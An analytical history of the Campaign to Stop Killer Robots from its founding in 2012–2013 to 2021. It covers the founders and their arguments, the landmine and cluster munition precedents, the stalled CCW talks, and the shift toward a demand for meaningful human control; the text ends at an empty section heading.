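# The Stop Killer Robots Coalition Before Nicole van Rooijen: Origins and Strategy from 2013

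## Who founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and why

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants states to agree a treaty on autonomous weapons. At a meeting in New York in October 2012, its founders decided to work together. They launched the coalition in London in April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Stop Killer Robots' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports more than 270 member organisations in 71 countries. Nicole van Rooijen, who came from the International Committee of the Red Cross, has been its executive director since January 2025.

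### The weapon and the forum

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The founders called these weapons "fully autonomous weapons" in their papers and "killer robots" in their slogans. A remotely piloted drone doesn't fit this definition because a person still looks at a screen and decides to fire, even though that person may be in Nevada, thousands of miles from the target.

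The campaign took its early definitions from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. A robot with a human "in the loop" fires only on a person's command. A robot with a human "on the loop" picks targets and fires by itself, while an operator watches and can override it. A robot with a human "out of the loop" picks targets and fires without any human input. *Losing Humanity* counts a weapon as fully autonomous if the human is out of the loop, or if the operator supervises so little that the weapon is effectively unsupervised.

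The distinction between existing weapons and those the campaign wanted to ban is harder to maintain than it seems. Since 1980 the US Navy has carried the Phalanx, a gun that finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles on its own. Human Rights Watch classed it as merely "automatic", because it runs a fixed programme in a structured setting, and treated it as a precursor. In 2010 South Korea began testing a sentry robot, the SGR-1, on its northern border. It needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. If so, switching modes would have made it the kind of weapon the campaign wanted to ban.

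States discuss killer robots under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that meets in Geneva. The parties can add protocols to it, as they did in 1995 to ban blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Varella (2024) described an example in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for that November's meeting only if the other states restricted observers, and the delegates ended up meeting informally. In September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), 70 parties supported moving to negotiations, which is a majority but not the consensus required.

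### From a scientists' committee to a coalition

Academics were the first to organise against autonomous weapons. In 2007, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield with no background in campaigning, began pressing states for a global code of conduct. In 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and two philosophers, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019), a study of how disarmament campaigns choose their issues, reports that Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross both declined to take up the issue at first as "too science-fiction".

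Two texts from 2011 show how slowly autonomous weapons became a separate subject from drones. Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, published one of them that April. *Borderless Battlefield* (Williams, 2011) is mostly about American drone killings in Pakistan and Yemen, and discusses machines with no human operator only near the end. An ethicist she quoted wanted officials who decide on unmanned weapons to be better informed and more closely monitored. Williams wrote that this was not enough for fully autonomous weapons, which "should be banned outright".

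The Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi followed in May with *Does Unmanned Make Unacceptable?*, a report by two of its policy officers, Oudes and Zwijnenburg (2011). They asked who answers for civilian deaths when no person is in the loop, and doubted that a machine could judge whether to hit an anti-aircraft gun on a school roof. They concluded that humans must stay in control of war, but asked for a debate rather than a treaty.

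Article 36, a British group tiny compared with Human Rights Watch, was the first NGO to demand an international ban. Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes had founded it in 2011, after years together on the campaign against cluster munitions. Article 36's *Killer robots debate gets serious* recounts that the group made its call in March 2012, building on ICRAC's work. Human Rights Watch was slower. Mary Wareham, then advocacy director of its arms division, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that the issue first appeared there in an October 2011 planning memo, which was then "passed around internally for about a year with no particular urgency".

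Representatives of seven NGOs founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012, according to the campaign's own launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen date the meeting to 17 November and name seven groups, three of which did not sit on the first steering committee. Article 36 also places the meeting in October, so the October date is safer.

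*Losing Humanity*, the first detailed case against autonomous weapons by an NGO, came out a month later, on 19 November. In it, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic asked states for a treaty, national bans and early legal reviews of any technology that could lead to such weapons. They also asked roboticists for a professional code of conduct.

Two days after that, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. For up to ten years, it generally allowed fully autonomous systems to deliver only non-lethal force, unless senior officials waived the rule. Human Rights Watch (2013) called this in effect the world's first moratorium, which overstated the restriction given the waiver. Article 36 took the directive as a sign of where the American military was heading.

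The campaign launched in London over two days. Campaigners met to plan on 22 April 2013. The launch statement reports 60 representatives of 33 NGOs at the meeting, while Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013) reports about 65 campaigners from 30 NGOs. The next day the organisers held a news conference, briefed members of parliament and sent a talking robot named David Wreckham round Parliament Square with bumper stickers. The Ministry of Defence replied, in a statement included in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London*, that it had no plans to replace skilled personnel with fully autonomous systems. It added that a human operator oversees the Phalanx even in automatic mode.

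Nine organisations made up the first steering committee. Five were international:

- Human Rights Watch
- ICRAC
- the Nobel Women's Initiative
- the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs
- the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom

The other four were national groups: Article 36, the Association for Aid and Relief Japan, Mines Action Canada and IKV Pax Christi. Only ICRAC existed specifically to work on this issue.

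### The case they made

The founders wanted a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of killer robots, which states would agree before the weapons were in general use. Williams gave the moral argument on launch day, saying that letting machines make life-or-death decisions on the battlefield "crosses a fundamental moral line". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots added four arguments about consequences.

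The founders argued that machines lack human judgement and cannot understand context, so they cannot tell soldiers from civilians or weigh expected civilian harm against the military gain, as the laws of war require. Human Rights Watch had given the example of a frightened civilian and a threatening fighter. A soldier tells them apart by understanding what each intends, which, on this view, a robot could not do.

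Of the four arguments, this one had the most legal support but was also the most vulnerable, because it rests on a forecast about technology. Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the Red Cross, had said in September 2011 that everything would depend on the quality of the sensors and the programming, and that such systems might even cause fewer civilian casualties. On Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, a reader who himself opposed killer robots complained that the Human Rights Watch report was full of unsupported assertions about what machines can't do. Article 36, a member of the coalition, also thought it might be unwise to tie the case too closely to what robots will or won't be able to do. These concerns were justified, because better machines could weaken this argument without affecting the moral objection.

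The founders were also concerned about accountability. They considered the commander, the programmer and the makers of the various parts, and found nobody who would clearly be responsible if a robot killed unlawfully. Without accountability, they argued, these people would have less reason to protect civilians, and victims would never see anyone punished. Human Rights Watch had put it more carefully in the longer report, saying that holding any of them liable would be "difficult and arguably unfair". Liability would still be possible in some cases. A commander who knowingly sends such a weapon into a crowded market, for example, has surely committed a crime, even if the weapon picked the individual targets. Accountability is mainly lacking when the machine does something nobody foresaw.

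The founders also feared an arms race. They named China, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as moving towards full autonomy in combat, and expected that once one of them deployed it, others would feel compelled to abandon restraint. They therefore wanted states to agree on "pre-emptive" controls, before money, momentum and new military doctrine made it hard to change course.

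The last argument was that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start, because fewer soldiers would die in them. This concern is serious but hardly specific to autonomous weapons. Williams had raised it in 2011 about unmanned weapons in general, and Oudes and Zwijnenburg had applied it to drones, which the campaign was not asking anyone to ban.

### The people and what they brought

Williams was the campaign's public voice. She had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, and in 2006 she founded the Nobel Women's Initiative with five other laureates. She commented at length on the draft of *Losing Humanity*, and Wareham credits her with coining the term "killer robots". She could also recruit other peace laureates, more than 20 of whom came to support the campaign, according to the Nobel Women's Initiative.

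Wareham already had experience running coalitions. She was a researcher for the New Zealand parliament before joining Williams in 1996 to help coordinate the landmine campaign. Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham* records that from 1998 she set up and coordinated Landmine Monitor, a research project that checks whether states comply with the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. She worked on the cluster munitions treaty at Oxfam New Zealand from 2006 to 2008, and coordinated the killer robots campaign from its start in 2012 until March 2021.

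The other leading figures had similar histories. Steve Goose ran the arms division at Human Rights Watch, chaired the joint landmine and cluster munition coalition, and had also worked on the blinding laser ban. He edited *Losing Humanity* and is married to Williams. Nash had coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition from 2004 to 2011, and Moyes had been its co-chair. Sharkey was the outsider, and by Wareham's account, Human Rights Watch approached him after talking to the NGOs it had worked with on cluster munitions.

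### Why a weapon without victims?

Fully autonomous weapons were a poor target by the usual standards of campaigning. Nobody could point to a civilian whom one had killed in war. The closest case was an accident that Oudes and Zwijnenburg mention, in which an automated air-defence gun killed nine people during a South African test in 2007. No government had offered to sponsor a ban, as Canada had for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. Two other weapons campaigns, on nuclear weapons and on explosive weapons in populated areas, were already competing for the same people's time.

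Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, explains the choice by pointing to the influence of gatekeepers. Her earlier research had found that the presence or absence of Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross did more than anything else to decide which weapons campaigns became prominent. On the day *Losing Humanity* appeared, she wrote on Duck of Minerva that a fringe issue had just acquired the credibility of one of the most central organisations in the field, and that a full report shows a commitment that a press release does not. Human Rights Watch had also separated killer robots from drones and put the protection of civilians first, which was the argument most likely to reach lawyers and soldiers. She predicted that the issue would move to the centre of humanitarian disarmament, the effort to ban or restrict weapons because of the harm they do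 to people, and it quickly did. In *The Politics of Advocacy*, for World Politics Review, she counted nine organisations on the steering committee within a month of the report and 29 members by the middle of May 2013.

However, the founders met in New York a month before the report came out, so the report cannot have brought them together. Some may well have come because Human Rights Watch, itself a founder, was coming, which would support a weaker version of Carpenter's view. But Article 36 had called for a ban seven months earlier without waiting for any gatekeeper.

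Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen mapped the links between NGO websites across six disarmament campaigns, interviewed campaigners and traced their careers. They found the same organisations and the same few people in campaign after campaign, with the people often moving from one employer to another. They conclude that a new campaign starts when an old one winds down and skilled people need something to do. Groups then hurry to start it first, because whoever starts a campaign decides how everyone else will talk about the issue. On this account, Article 36 acted first, in March 2012, and Human Rights Watch followed so as not to lose control of the issue. They argue that both groups asked for a ban because they knew how to win bans, whereas regulation would have needed the technical expertise of ICRAC's scientists. They quote Wareham as saying, "We don't do arms control."

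This account is convincing about who founded the campaign, but less so about their motives. Wareham's planning memo predates Article 36's call by five months, so Human Rights Watch was not simply reacting to a rival. Nor did the NGOs impose a ban on scientists who wanted regulation. Sharkey had begun with a code of conduct, but ICRAC says it has urged states to discuss a prohibition since 2009, and Article 36's *Killer Robots* notes that the group's own staff belonged to ICRAC. The point about spare capacity is also hard to reconcile with the two campaigns that were already running. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen answer that competition can push groups to launch too early. That may be true, but a theory that fits groups both with and without spare capacity is hard to prove wrong. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen also infer the career motive from the pattern, and none of the campaigners they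 quote describes choosing killer robots for that reason.

The founders had a simpler reason for choosing these weapons. They wanted to act before there were any victims. Goose said at the launch that a ban was urgent before investment and doctrine made the weapons impossible to stop. He had seen states do this in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers before the lasers came into general use. This explains much of the choice of weapon, but not why the campaign began when it did. Sharkey had been warning about the same technology since 2007, and Moyes had wanted a campaign as early as March 2008 but found little support for it at the NGO where he then worked. By 2012 the cluster munitions treaty was in force, and Moyes and Nash had their own organisation. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen therefore explain the timing better, even if careerism is left out of their account. Carpenter better explains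 why the campaign grew so quickly once Human Rights Watch was involved.

The campaigners knew that acting early had a disadvantage. Laura Boillot of Article 36, who had earlier directed the Cluster Munition Coalition, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns had relied heavily on bringing in the victims' perspective, and that "we can't do that with killer robots."

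## The landmine and cluster munition treaties as a model

Boillot's admission matters because the founders copied almost everything else from the earlier campaigns. Goose writes in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* that they modelled the coalition on the campaigns that had won bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.

Under this model, campaigners form one coalition with one demand, document the harm a weapon does, and make its use shameful. They recruit willing states and first seek an agreement through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). When consensus fails there, they leave the CCW process with those states, which adopt a treaty by vote. Campaigners then rely on stigma to restrain the states that did not join.

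### The Ottawa process

Six NGOs launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. By 1999 it had more than 1,200 member organisations in 80 countries, according to Williams (1999) in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*. She attributed much of its success to its loose structure. It had no secretariat or central office. Members agreed on the ban but otherwise did whatever suited their own mandate and country.

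Many of these groups worked in mined countries and had seen the damage at first hand. The Red Cross and human rights organisations published casualty data from field hospitals, and photographs of amputees showed the people behind the numbers. The campaigners compared mines to weapons of mass destruction, since both kill indiscriminately, and published lists of the governments that supported and opposed a ban. The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer write in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), a comparison of landmines, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons, that the campaigners also presented civilians as the most likely victims "despite data to the contrary". Sauer belongs to ICRAC, so the criticism comes from a sympathetic source.

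The parties to the CCW then held their first Review Conference in 1995 and 1996 but could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines. They settled for rules that distinguished "dumb" mines from "smart" ones, which switch themselves off. Meanwhile, the campaigners had asked governments that wanted a ban to identify themselves, and met with them in Geneva in the spring of 1996. On 3 May, as the conference closed, Canada offered to host a meeting of this group.

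The group met in Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting, Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, challenged the governments to negotiate a ban treaty within a year. The challenge horrified even the governments that wanted a ban, while the campaigners stood up and cheered, according to Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights' *Protection from Landmines and Non Violence*. Austria supplied a draft, and delegates worked on it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels before the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997.

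No state could veto a decision in the Ottawa process. Decisions required a two-thirds majority, and only states that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights, while others could attend as observers, as NGOs did. China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States took part and tried to weaken the text. In December 1997, after 14 months of talks, 121 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty.

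### Cluster munitions and blinding lasers

The Oslo process repeated the pattern ten years later. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs, many of which fail to explode on landing and can explode later when a child or farmer picks them up, so campaigners called them "de facto landmines". At the CCW's Review Conference in 2006, only 25 states backed a Swedish declaration on cluster munitions. Norway then invited willing states to Oslo, despite fears that too few would come. Several middle-sized European countries came, and delegates adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008. The CCW talks on these weapons continued until 2011, when they failed.

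The ban on blinding lasers came about differently. Sweden and Switzerland called for one in 1986, and between 1989 and 1991 the Red Cross held four meetings of military, medical and legal experts. The Red Cross mostly used expertise to persuade governments, rather than shaming them. The United States went from opposing a ban to leading support for it, and won a narrow text that covers only lasers designed to blind permanently. The CCW's parties adopted it by consensus in October 1995.

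Human Rights Watch's November 2015 memo *Precedent for Preemption* offered this protocol to diplomats as proof that states can ban a weapon before anyone deploys it. The founders were therefore combining two different precedents. The laser ban was pre-emptive and had the major powers' consent, whereas the mine and cluster munition treaties were adopted without that consent and after thousands of casualties. None of the three shows that campaigners can win a pre-emptive ban against the major powers' wishes.

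### Does the model fit autonomous weapons?

Past disarmament shows that a ban on autonomous weapons "is achievable and would be effective", Human Rights Watch (2016) concluded. The inference needs six premises, which the founders never listed in this form:

1. Campaigners can show the harm.
2. The weapon belongs to a recognisable category.
3. It breaches a rule of war that states already accept.
4. Armies can do without it.
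5. Some state will sponsor the talks.
6. A treaty works even if the major military powers stay out.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons lack victims to point to, and Rosert and Sauer add that these weapons won't cause a typical injury, such as the loss of a leg to a mine or of sight to a laser. A person killed by an autonomous weapon dies from a bullet or a blast, like anyone else in war. Campaigners can reply that blinding lasers had few victims either, and that the Red Cross instead used photographs of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War. But people already knew and feared blindness, and no old photograph shows what is distinctive about being killed by an algorithm.

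Autonomous weapons are even harder to define as a category, because engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and an autonomous drone may look just like a remotely piloted one. Sauer (2021) explains in *Stepping back from the brink* that what counts as human control also depends on the setting. A frigate that fires automatically at incoming missiles for a few minutes on the open sea can still be under human control, but a tank gun in a city would need a person to trigger every shell. The laser protocol shows that states can ban one use of a technology without banning a whole class of hardware, since it still allows range-finders and targeting lasers. Compliance would be hard to check, however, because full autonomy may depend only on a software switch, as Sauer (2016) points out in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, and an inspector cannot easily tell how a soldier set it earlier.

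Campaigners against autonomous weapons also have less settled law to appeal to. Earlier campaigners could argue that mines fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers and that blinding lasers cause unnecessary suffering. Autonomous weapons don't necessarily do either, and the technology may improve. They do violate the principle that a person must control the weapon, but that principle isn't yet a binding rule. Human Rights Watch answers this problem convincingly with the example of the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. India thought the lasers were already illegal, while Argentina saw a gap in the law. States adopted the protocol despite this disagreement because a specific rule would end the argument. The case suggests that a campaign can win without first proving a breach of existing law, although such a breach helps.

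The comparison is weakest on military value. Blinding lasers were a niche weapon, and armies could partly replace mines and cluster munitions with other weapons. An autonomous weapon can fight without a radio link that an enemy can jam and without waiting for a human to decide, and one operator can direct dozens of them. *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald 2017) describes this as potentially the most important difference from landmines, since states will hesitate to give up a weapon that a rival may keep. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, the legal scholar Crootof (2015) likewise accused Human Rights Watch of failing to address crucial distinctions between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. That is slightly unfair, because the memo has a section on differences. Human Rights Watch argues there that autonomous weapons would revolutionise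 war and so need a ban all the more, but that does not make a ban any easier to get.

Two replies are stronger. The first is that armies also thought mines indispensable until studies showed that they had little effect on the outcome of wars. Campaigners helped to make mines look dispensable, and might do the same for autonomous weapons. The second comes from the Red Cross's 1991 meeting on lasers, where experts predicted that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. Cheap weapons spread, so an army may prefer that nobody has them. This argument applies at least as strongly to autonomy, which is largely software that people can copy or steal, but it has not yet persuaded the states in the lead.

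The campaign still had no sponsor by 2020, and Canada and Norway had stayed fairly quiet. Rosert and Sauer counted 30 states behind the campaign's demand, with Austria the only one from the European Union. They cite a rule of thumb that a new norm spreads by itself once about a third of all states, or some 65, accept it. But Norway had started with 25 states behind the Swedish declaration, so 30 was not hopeless. The bigger problem was that the campaign lacked influential states and a government willing to host and pay for negotiations.

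The evidence on treaties without the major powers has become more mixed. Rosert and Sauer credit the Mine Ban Treaty with almost ending the use, production and trade of anti-personnel mines, and with influencing states outside it. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026). But in 2025 and 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the mine treaty, Ukraine suspended it, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. All cited national security. If stigma could not keep members that felt threatened in a treaty, it is unlikely to restrain a major power that never joined. Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatise, because witnesses can recognise a mine but may not know whether a person or a program chose a drone's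 target.

### What Rosert and Sauer would have done

Rosert and Sauer still wanted a treaty, but they advised the campaign to argue mainly from human dignity, because that argument would hold even if sensors improved. Campaigners could fairly reply that Williams had spoken of a moral line on launch day and that the 2015 laser memo appealed to public conscience, so the disagreement is about emphasis.

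Rosert and Sauer also wanted the campaign to demand a general duty to keep weapons under human control, instead of a ban. States would then have to define human control rather than a forbidden class of weapon, and Horowitz and Macdonald had already warned that the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" leaves as much room for dispute. The campaign's proposal of November 2019 combined prohibitions with positive obligations, as Docherty (2020), a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and Harvard, explains. Rosert and Sauer welcomed this as a step toward their position.

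Their advice on the forum is the least convincing. They wanted the campaign to stay in the CCW and contest its consensus rule, which is a tradition rather than a requirement of the convention. The parties could in theory vote, but the states that would lose have every reason to block a vote, and others have been reluctant to force one, as in the later dispute with Russia over the rules of procedure. Even a successful vote might only produce a protocol that the losing states refuse to join, and a process outside the CCW would have given the campaign the same result.

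### The CCW talks, 2014 to 2021

The CCW's parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013, the year the campaign launched, and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Human Rights Watch wanted the Review Conference of December 2016 to open negotiations, with a protocol to follow within one or two years. Instead, the conference created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017.

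The group's mandate allowed it only to discuss the subject and report back. In November 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They also told the group to consider "aspects of the normative and operational framework", wording that did not commit them to a treaty. The pandemic then disrupted the ten days of meetings planned for 2020.

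Support for new law grew faster than the mandate:

| Date | States in favour |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | 14 calling for a pre-emptive ban |
| May 2020 | 30 backing the campaign's call for a ban or treaty |
| September 2021 | Most of those at the CCW meeting, for a new binding instrument |

These figures measure slightly different things, since a state can want a binding instrument without wanting a ban. Rosert and Sauer describe all 30 supporters in 2020 as CCW parties, whereas Sauer counts 26 of them as parties in a later article. The 2021 majority comes from ActuIA's *Report calls for new treaty to protect people from killer robots*, which lists Chile, Mexico and Brazil among the states urging negotiations.

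None of this changed the positions of the states that could in practice veto a decision. The next Review Conference met from 13 to 17 December 2021 and agreed on little more than further talks.

### Why the campaign stayed

The landmine campaign left the CCW after one failed Review Conference, in 1996, and the cluster munition campaign did the same in 2006. The killer robots campaign stayed in the CCW through two failed Review Conferences. Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who had predicted the campaign's rise, discussed this longer stay in *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*, written for World Politics Review just after the 2021 conference. She argues that campaigners use the CCW to recruit friendly states, since the diplomats who deal with such weapons all gather there. On this view, the ten years had not been a failure, because states would go elsewhere only after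 the CCW had been tried and had failed.

She gives three reasons for the delay. The pandemic kept people out of the corridors and cafés where alliances form. The harm was speculative, and no great power was leading the effort. Campaigners also disagreed about what exactly was wrong with the weapons. The last two reasons are plausible, but the pandemic can't explain why campaigners stayed in the CCW in 2016. Human Rights Watch was asking for a CCW protocol in 2015, with the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent, which contradicts her claim that campaigners had "always hoped" to leave.

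She also treats the 2016 conference as a failure like those of 1996 and 2006, which seems wrong. It gave the campaign a formal expert group at a time when only 14 states wanted a ban. Leaving then would have meant giving up a process that was still advancing, with few allies to take along. By December 2021 the talks had stalled and the campaign had more allies, so the case for leaving was much stronger. Human Rights Watch (2021) was already suggesting a stand-alone process or the UN General Assembly before that month's conference opened. But no government offered to host a meeting in 2021, as Canada had done on the day the 1996 conference ended.

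Sauer credits the CCW talks with spreading information and developing the idea of human control, even if a treaty eventually comes from elsewhere. But Human Rights Watch had lost patience with them by November 2022. Its *An Agenda for Action* (2022) recommends a new forum with a common purpose, decisions by vote, clear deadlines and an inclusive process, much like the Ottawa process. Carpenter had predicted that the next meeting about a treaty would not be in Geneva, but states were still talking there in September 2026.

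### Adapting the model

Campaigners now think the model needs changes. For its May 2026 guide, the Harvard clinic interviewed fourteen of them, including van Rooijen and two of her colleagues. As expected of people who work in the field, all valued humanitarian disarmament, but they also spoke frankly about its problems. Funding for humanitarian work fell by more than 30 percent between 2024 and 2025, stricter American visa rules made it harder to reach the UN in New York, and fear had made the public more receptive to arguments for rearmament.

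The clinic advises keeping the humanitarian purpose and the goal of binding law, but spending less effort on diplomats in Geneva and New York and more on officials and voters at home, where governments decide their positions. It says national groups should lead this work because they know what people in their own country fear. The clinic also recommends more cooperation between campaigns, and van Rooijen told the interviewers, "Joining forces we stand stronger." It recommends regional meetings too, like those that Costa Rica, the Philippines and Trinidad and Tobago have hosted on autonomous weapons.

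The landmine campaign set human suffering against the security of states. In its biggest departure from that model, the clinic now suggests telling governments that a ban serves their security, because it keeps a weapon out of their enemies' hands and lowers the risk that a conflict will escalate. Similar reasoning helped persuade armies to accept a ban on blinding lasers, and it at least addresses the military value that makes autonomous weapons so much harder to ban than mines.

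## How the demand and the message changed, 2013 to 2021

At its launch in April 2013, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, making or using fully autonomous weapons, through a treaty backed by national laws. By the end of 2021, it wanted to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. By then it also presented killer robots as the worst case of a wider problem, the reduction of people to data.

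### What would a comprehensive ban cover?

Autonomy is something a weapon does, sometimes for only a few seconds, rather than a kind of object like a landmine. Moyes (2019), in *Target profiles*, explains the difficulty by looking at what the commander decides. An artillery officer decides where and when a shell will land. A soldier who lays a mine decides only what kind of thing it will hit, and the mine goes off when its sensor detects a match with a stored description, which Moyes calls a target profile. For a common type of anti-personnel mine, the profile is anything that presses down with more than 10 kilograms. For an anti-vehicle mine, it is more than 150 kilograms. Some torpedoes use sound in the same way, and some missile-defence systems use radar. A killer robot might have a more complex profile and search a larger area for longer, but it would work on the same principle.

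If campaigners asked for a ban on every weapon that works like this, navies would refuse to give up their missile defences. Germany proposed a much narrower definition, limited to weapons that reason about how to reach their goals, which would have excluded the weapons armies already had.

The campaign's first statements left unclear how much human control it was demanding. The launch statement objected to weapons that operate "without human supervision", which doesn't rule out a gun that a sailor watches over. But on the same day, Steve Goose said in a Human Rights Watch release (2013) that a human should always be "in-the-loop". *Losing Humanity* uses that term to mean that a person orders each shot, a requirement the Phalanx would not meet in automatic mode.

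Critics thought the ban unnecessary as well as vague. Alistair Burt, a British Foreign Office minister, told parliament in March 2013 that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. On this view, the law already forbids attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from fighters, whatever does the shooting, so machines that can't comply are already illegal to use and there is no need to ban those that can. In a 2011 paper, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and considered this legal if the system could be shown to apply the rules.

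The American roboticist Ronald Arkin went further, arguing that robots might one day spare more civilians than soldiers do. A robot would not have to shoot first to protect itself, he reasoned, and it would not panic or take revenge. It would also need software to block unlawful shots, which he called an "ethical governor". If he was right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

Article 36 replied that a programmer couldn't solve the legal rules, because no formula fixes how much civilian harm is excessive for a given military gain. Somebody has to make a moral judgement and be free to decide otherwise. This doesn't refute Arkin, since a machine that makes no moral judgements might still kill fewer civilians. Article 36 had a stronger point against the British government. Ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control, but their own military thought the law allowed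 attacks without it, so existing law couldn't guarantee that control.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36 made these arguments in a paper on British policy in April 2013, the month of the launch. It asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", a phrase the group had coined. Article 36 (2016) later derived the idea from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding why, is not really in control.

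The words "individual attacks" matter because the laws of war require a commander to judge each attack. If a weapon could roam for weeks, striking one target after another, an army might call the whole operation a single attack and approve it once. Others soon dropped these words, and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that people were now reading the shortened phrase as control over weapons, over certain functions of weapons, or over attacks.

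Article 36 said that control requires an operator who knows what the weapon will recognise as a target, what else is in the area and what the commander wants to achieve, and who has time to judge and act on this. The weapon should be predictable and reliable, and its users should understand how it works. The setting matters just as much. In places of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer search means less control, because people and vehicles come and go after the operator has decided. People must also be accountable, including those who build the weapon and supply the information.

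None of this sets a maximum area or a maximum number of minutes. Article 36 answered that "meaningful" was meant to open a negotiation, and that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Harvard pointed out that courts already work with standards such as "effective control". But courts had years of cases to define those standards, while an army has to decide what "meaningful" requires before it buys a weapon.

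The idea of meaningful human control also changed the definition of the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2012) had defined fully autonomous weapons as those that could select and engage targets "without human intervention". By April 2016, Human Rights Watch (2016) was writing "without meaningful human control". Under the new wording, intervention by a person who doesn't understand what is happening is no longer enough to make a weapon acceptable, but a weapon that attacks without further intervention may be acceptable if a person has limited it well enough beforehand.

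### The treaty the campaign proposed

The campaign turned this into a treaty outline in November 2019. Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), which Docherty drafted with her students, proposes a treaty covering every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor data. States would accept a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, in policing as well as war. They would ban weapons that by their nature lack such control, for example because machine learning has made them too complex for users to understand. For all other covered weapons, they would accept positive obligations, such as limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate.

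In the outline, Docherty wrote tentatively that the prohibitions "could also extend" to weapons that target people. A year later, Stop Killer Robots wrote in its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Policy Brief* (2020) that states must prohibit these weapons. By August 2021 this was a settled part of the campaign's policy. In *Drawing bold moral lines against autonomy in weapon systems*, Moyes (2021) listed the campaign's demands: prohibit systems that target human beings, prohibit systems that cannot be used with meaningful human control, and regulate all others.

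A critic could say with some justification that the campaign abandoned its call for a ban. It wanted a comprehensive ban in 2013 but no longer did in 2021, and a duty to regulate autonomous weapons assumes that armies will have them. In its *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021), the campaign even reassured governments that a ban on targeting people would not require most militaries to change their practice. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* now uses "autonomous weapons" for the whole range of systems and "fully autonomous weapons" only for those that escape human control.

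Campaigners, however, still described their demand as a ban. The 2019 outline was meant "effectively to ban" fully autonomous weapons, and in the same month Human Rights Watch (2019) published a campaign statement asking for a treaty to ban them. Docherty (2020), in a companion paper with the same title as the outline, argued that the positive obligations fill a gap and create no exceptions to the ban. She could also have cited the NGO Article 36, which had combined a ban with a duty of human control since April 2013.

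Both readings are partly right. The campaign made its ban on weapons that nobody can control more precise. It also went beyond the 2013 demand by seeking to ban all weapons that target people, even those under human control. But it dropped its objection to machines that pick and attack targets by themselves if the targets are objects and the operator has set tight limits.

The change made diplomacy easier. Moyes reported that many states' papers in June 2021 had the same structure of prohibitions and regulations, as did the position the Red Cross had announced the month before. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021* (2024) counted 70 countries in favour of such a treaty, including countries that had only joined group statements. By the same method, the campaign had already counted more than 65 in 2020. Only 30 countries had explicitly called for a ban by November 2020, but comparing that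 figure with the 70 exaggerates the new policy's effect because the 30 excludes countries that had only joined group statements.

### Four weapons under the old and new demands

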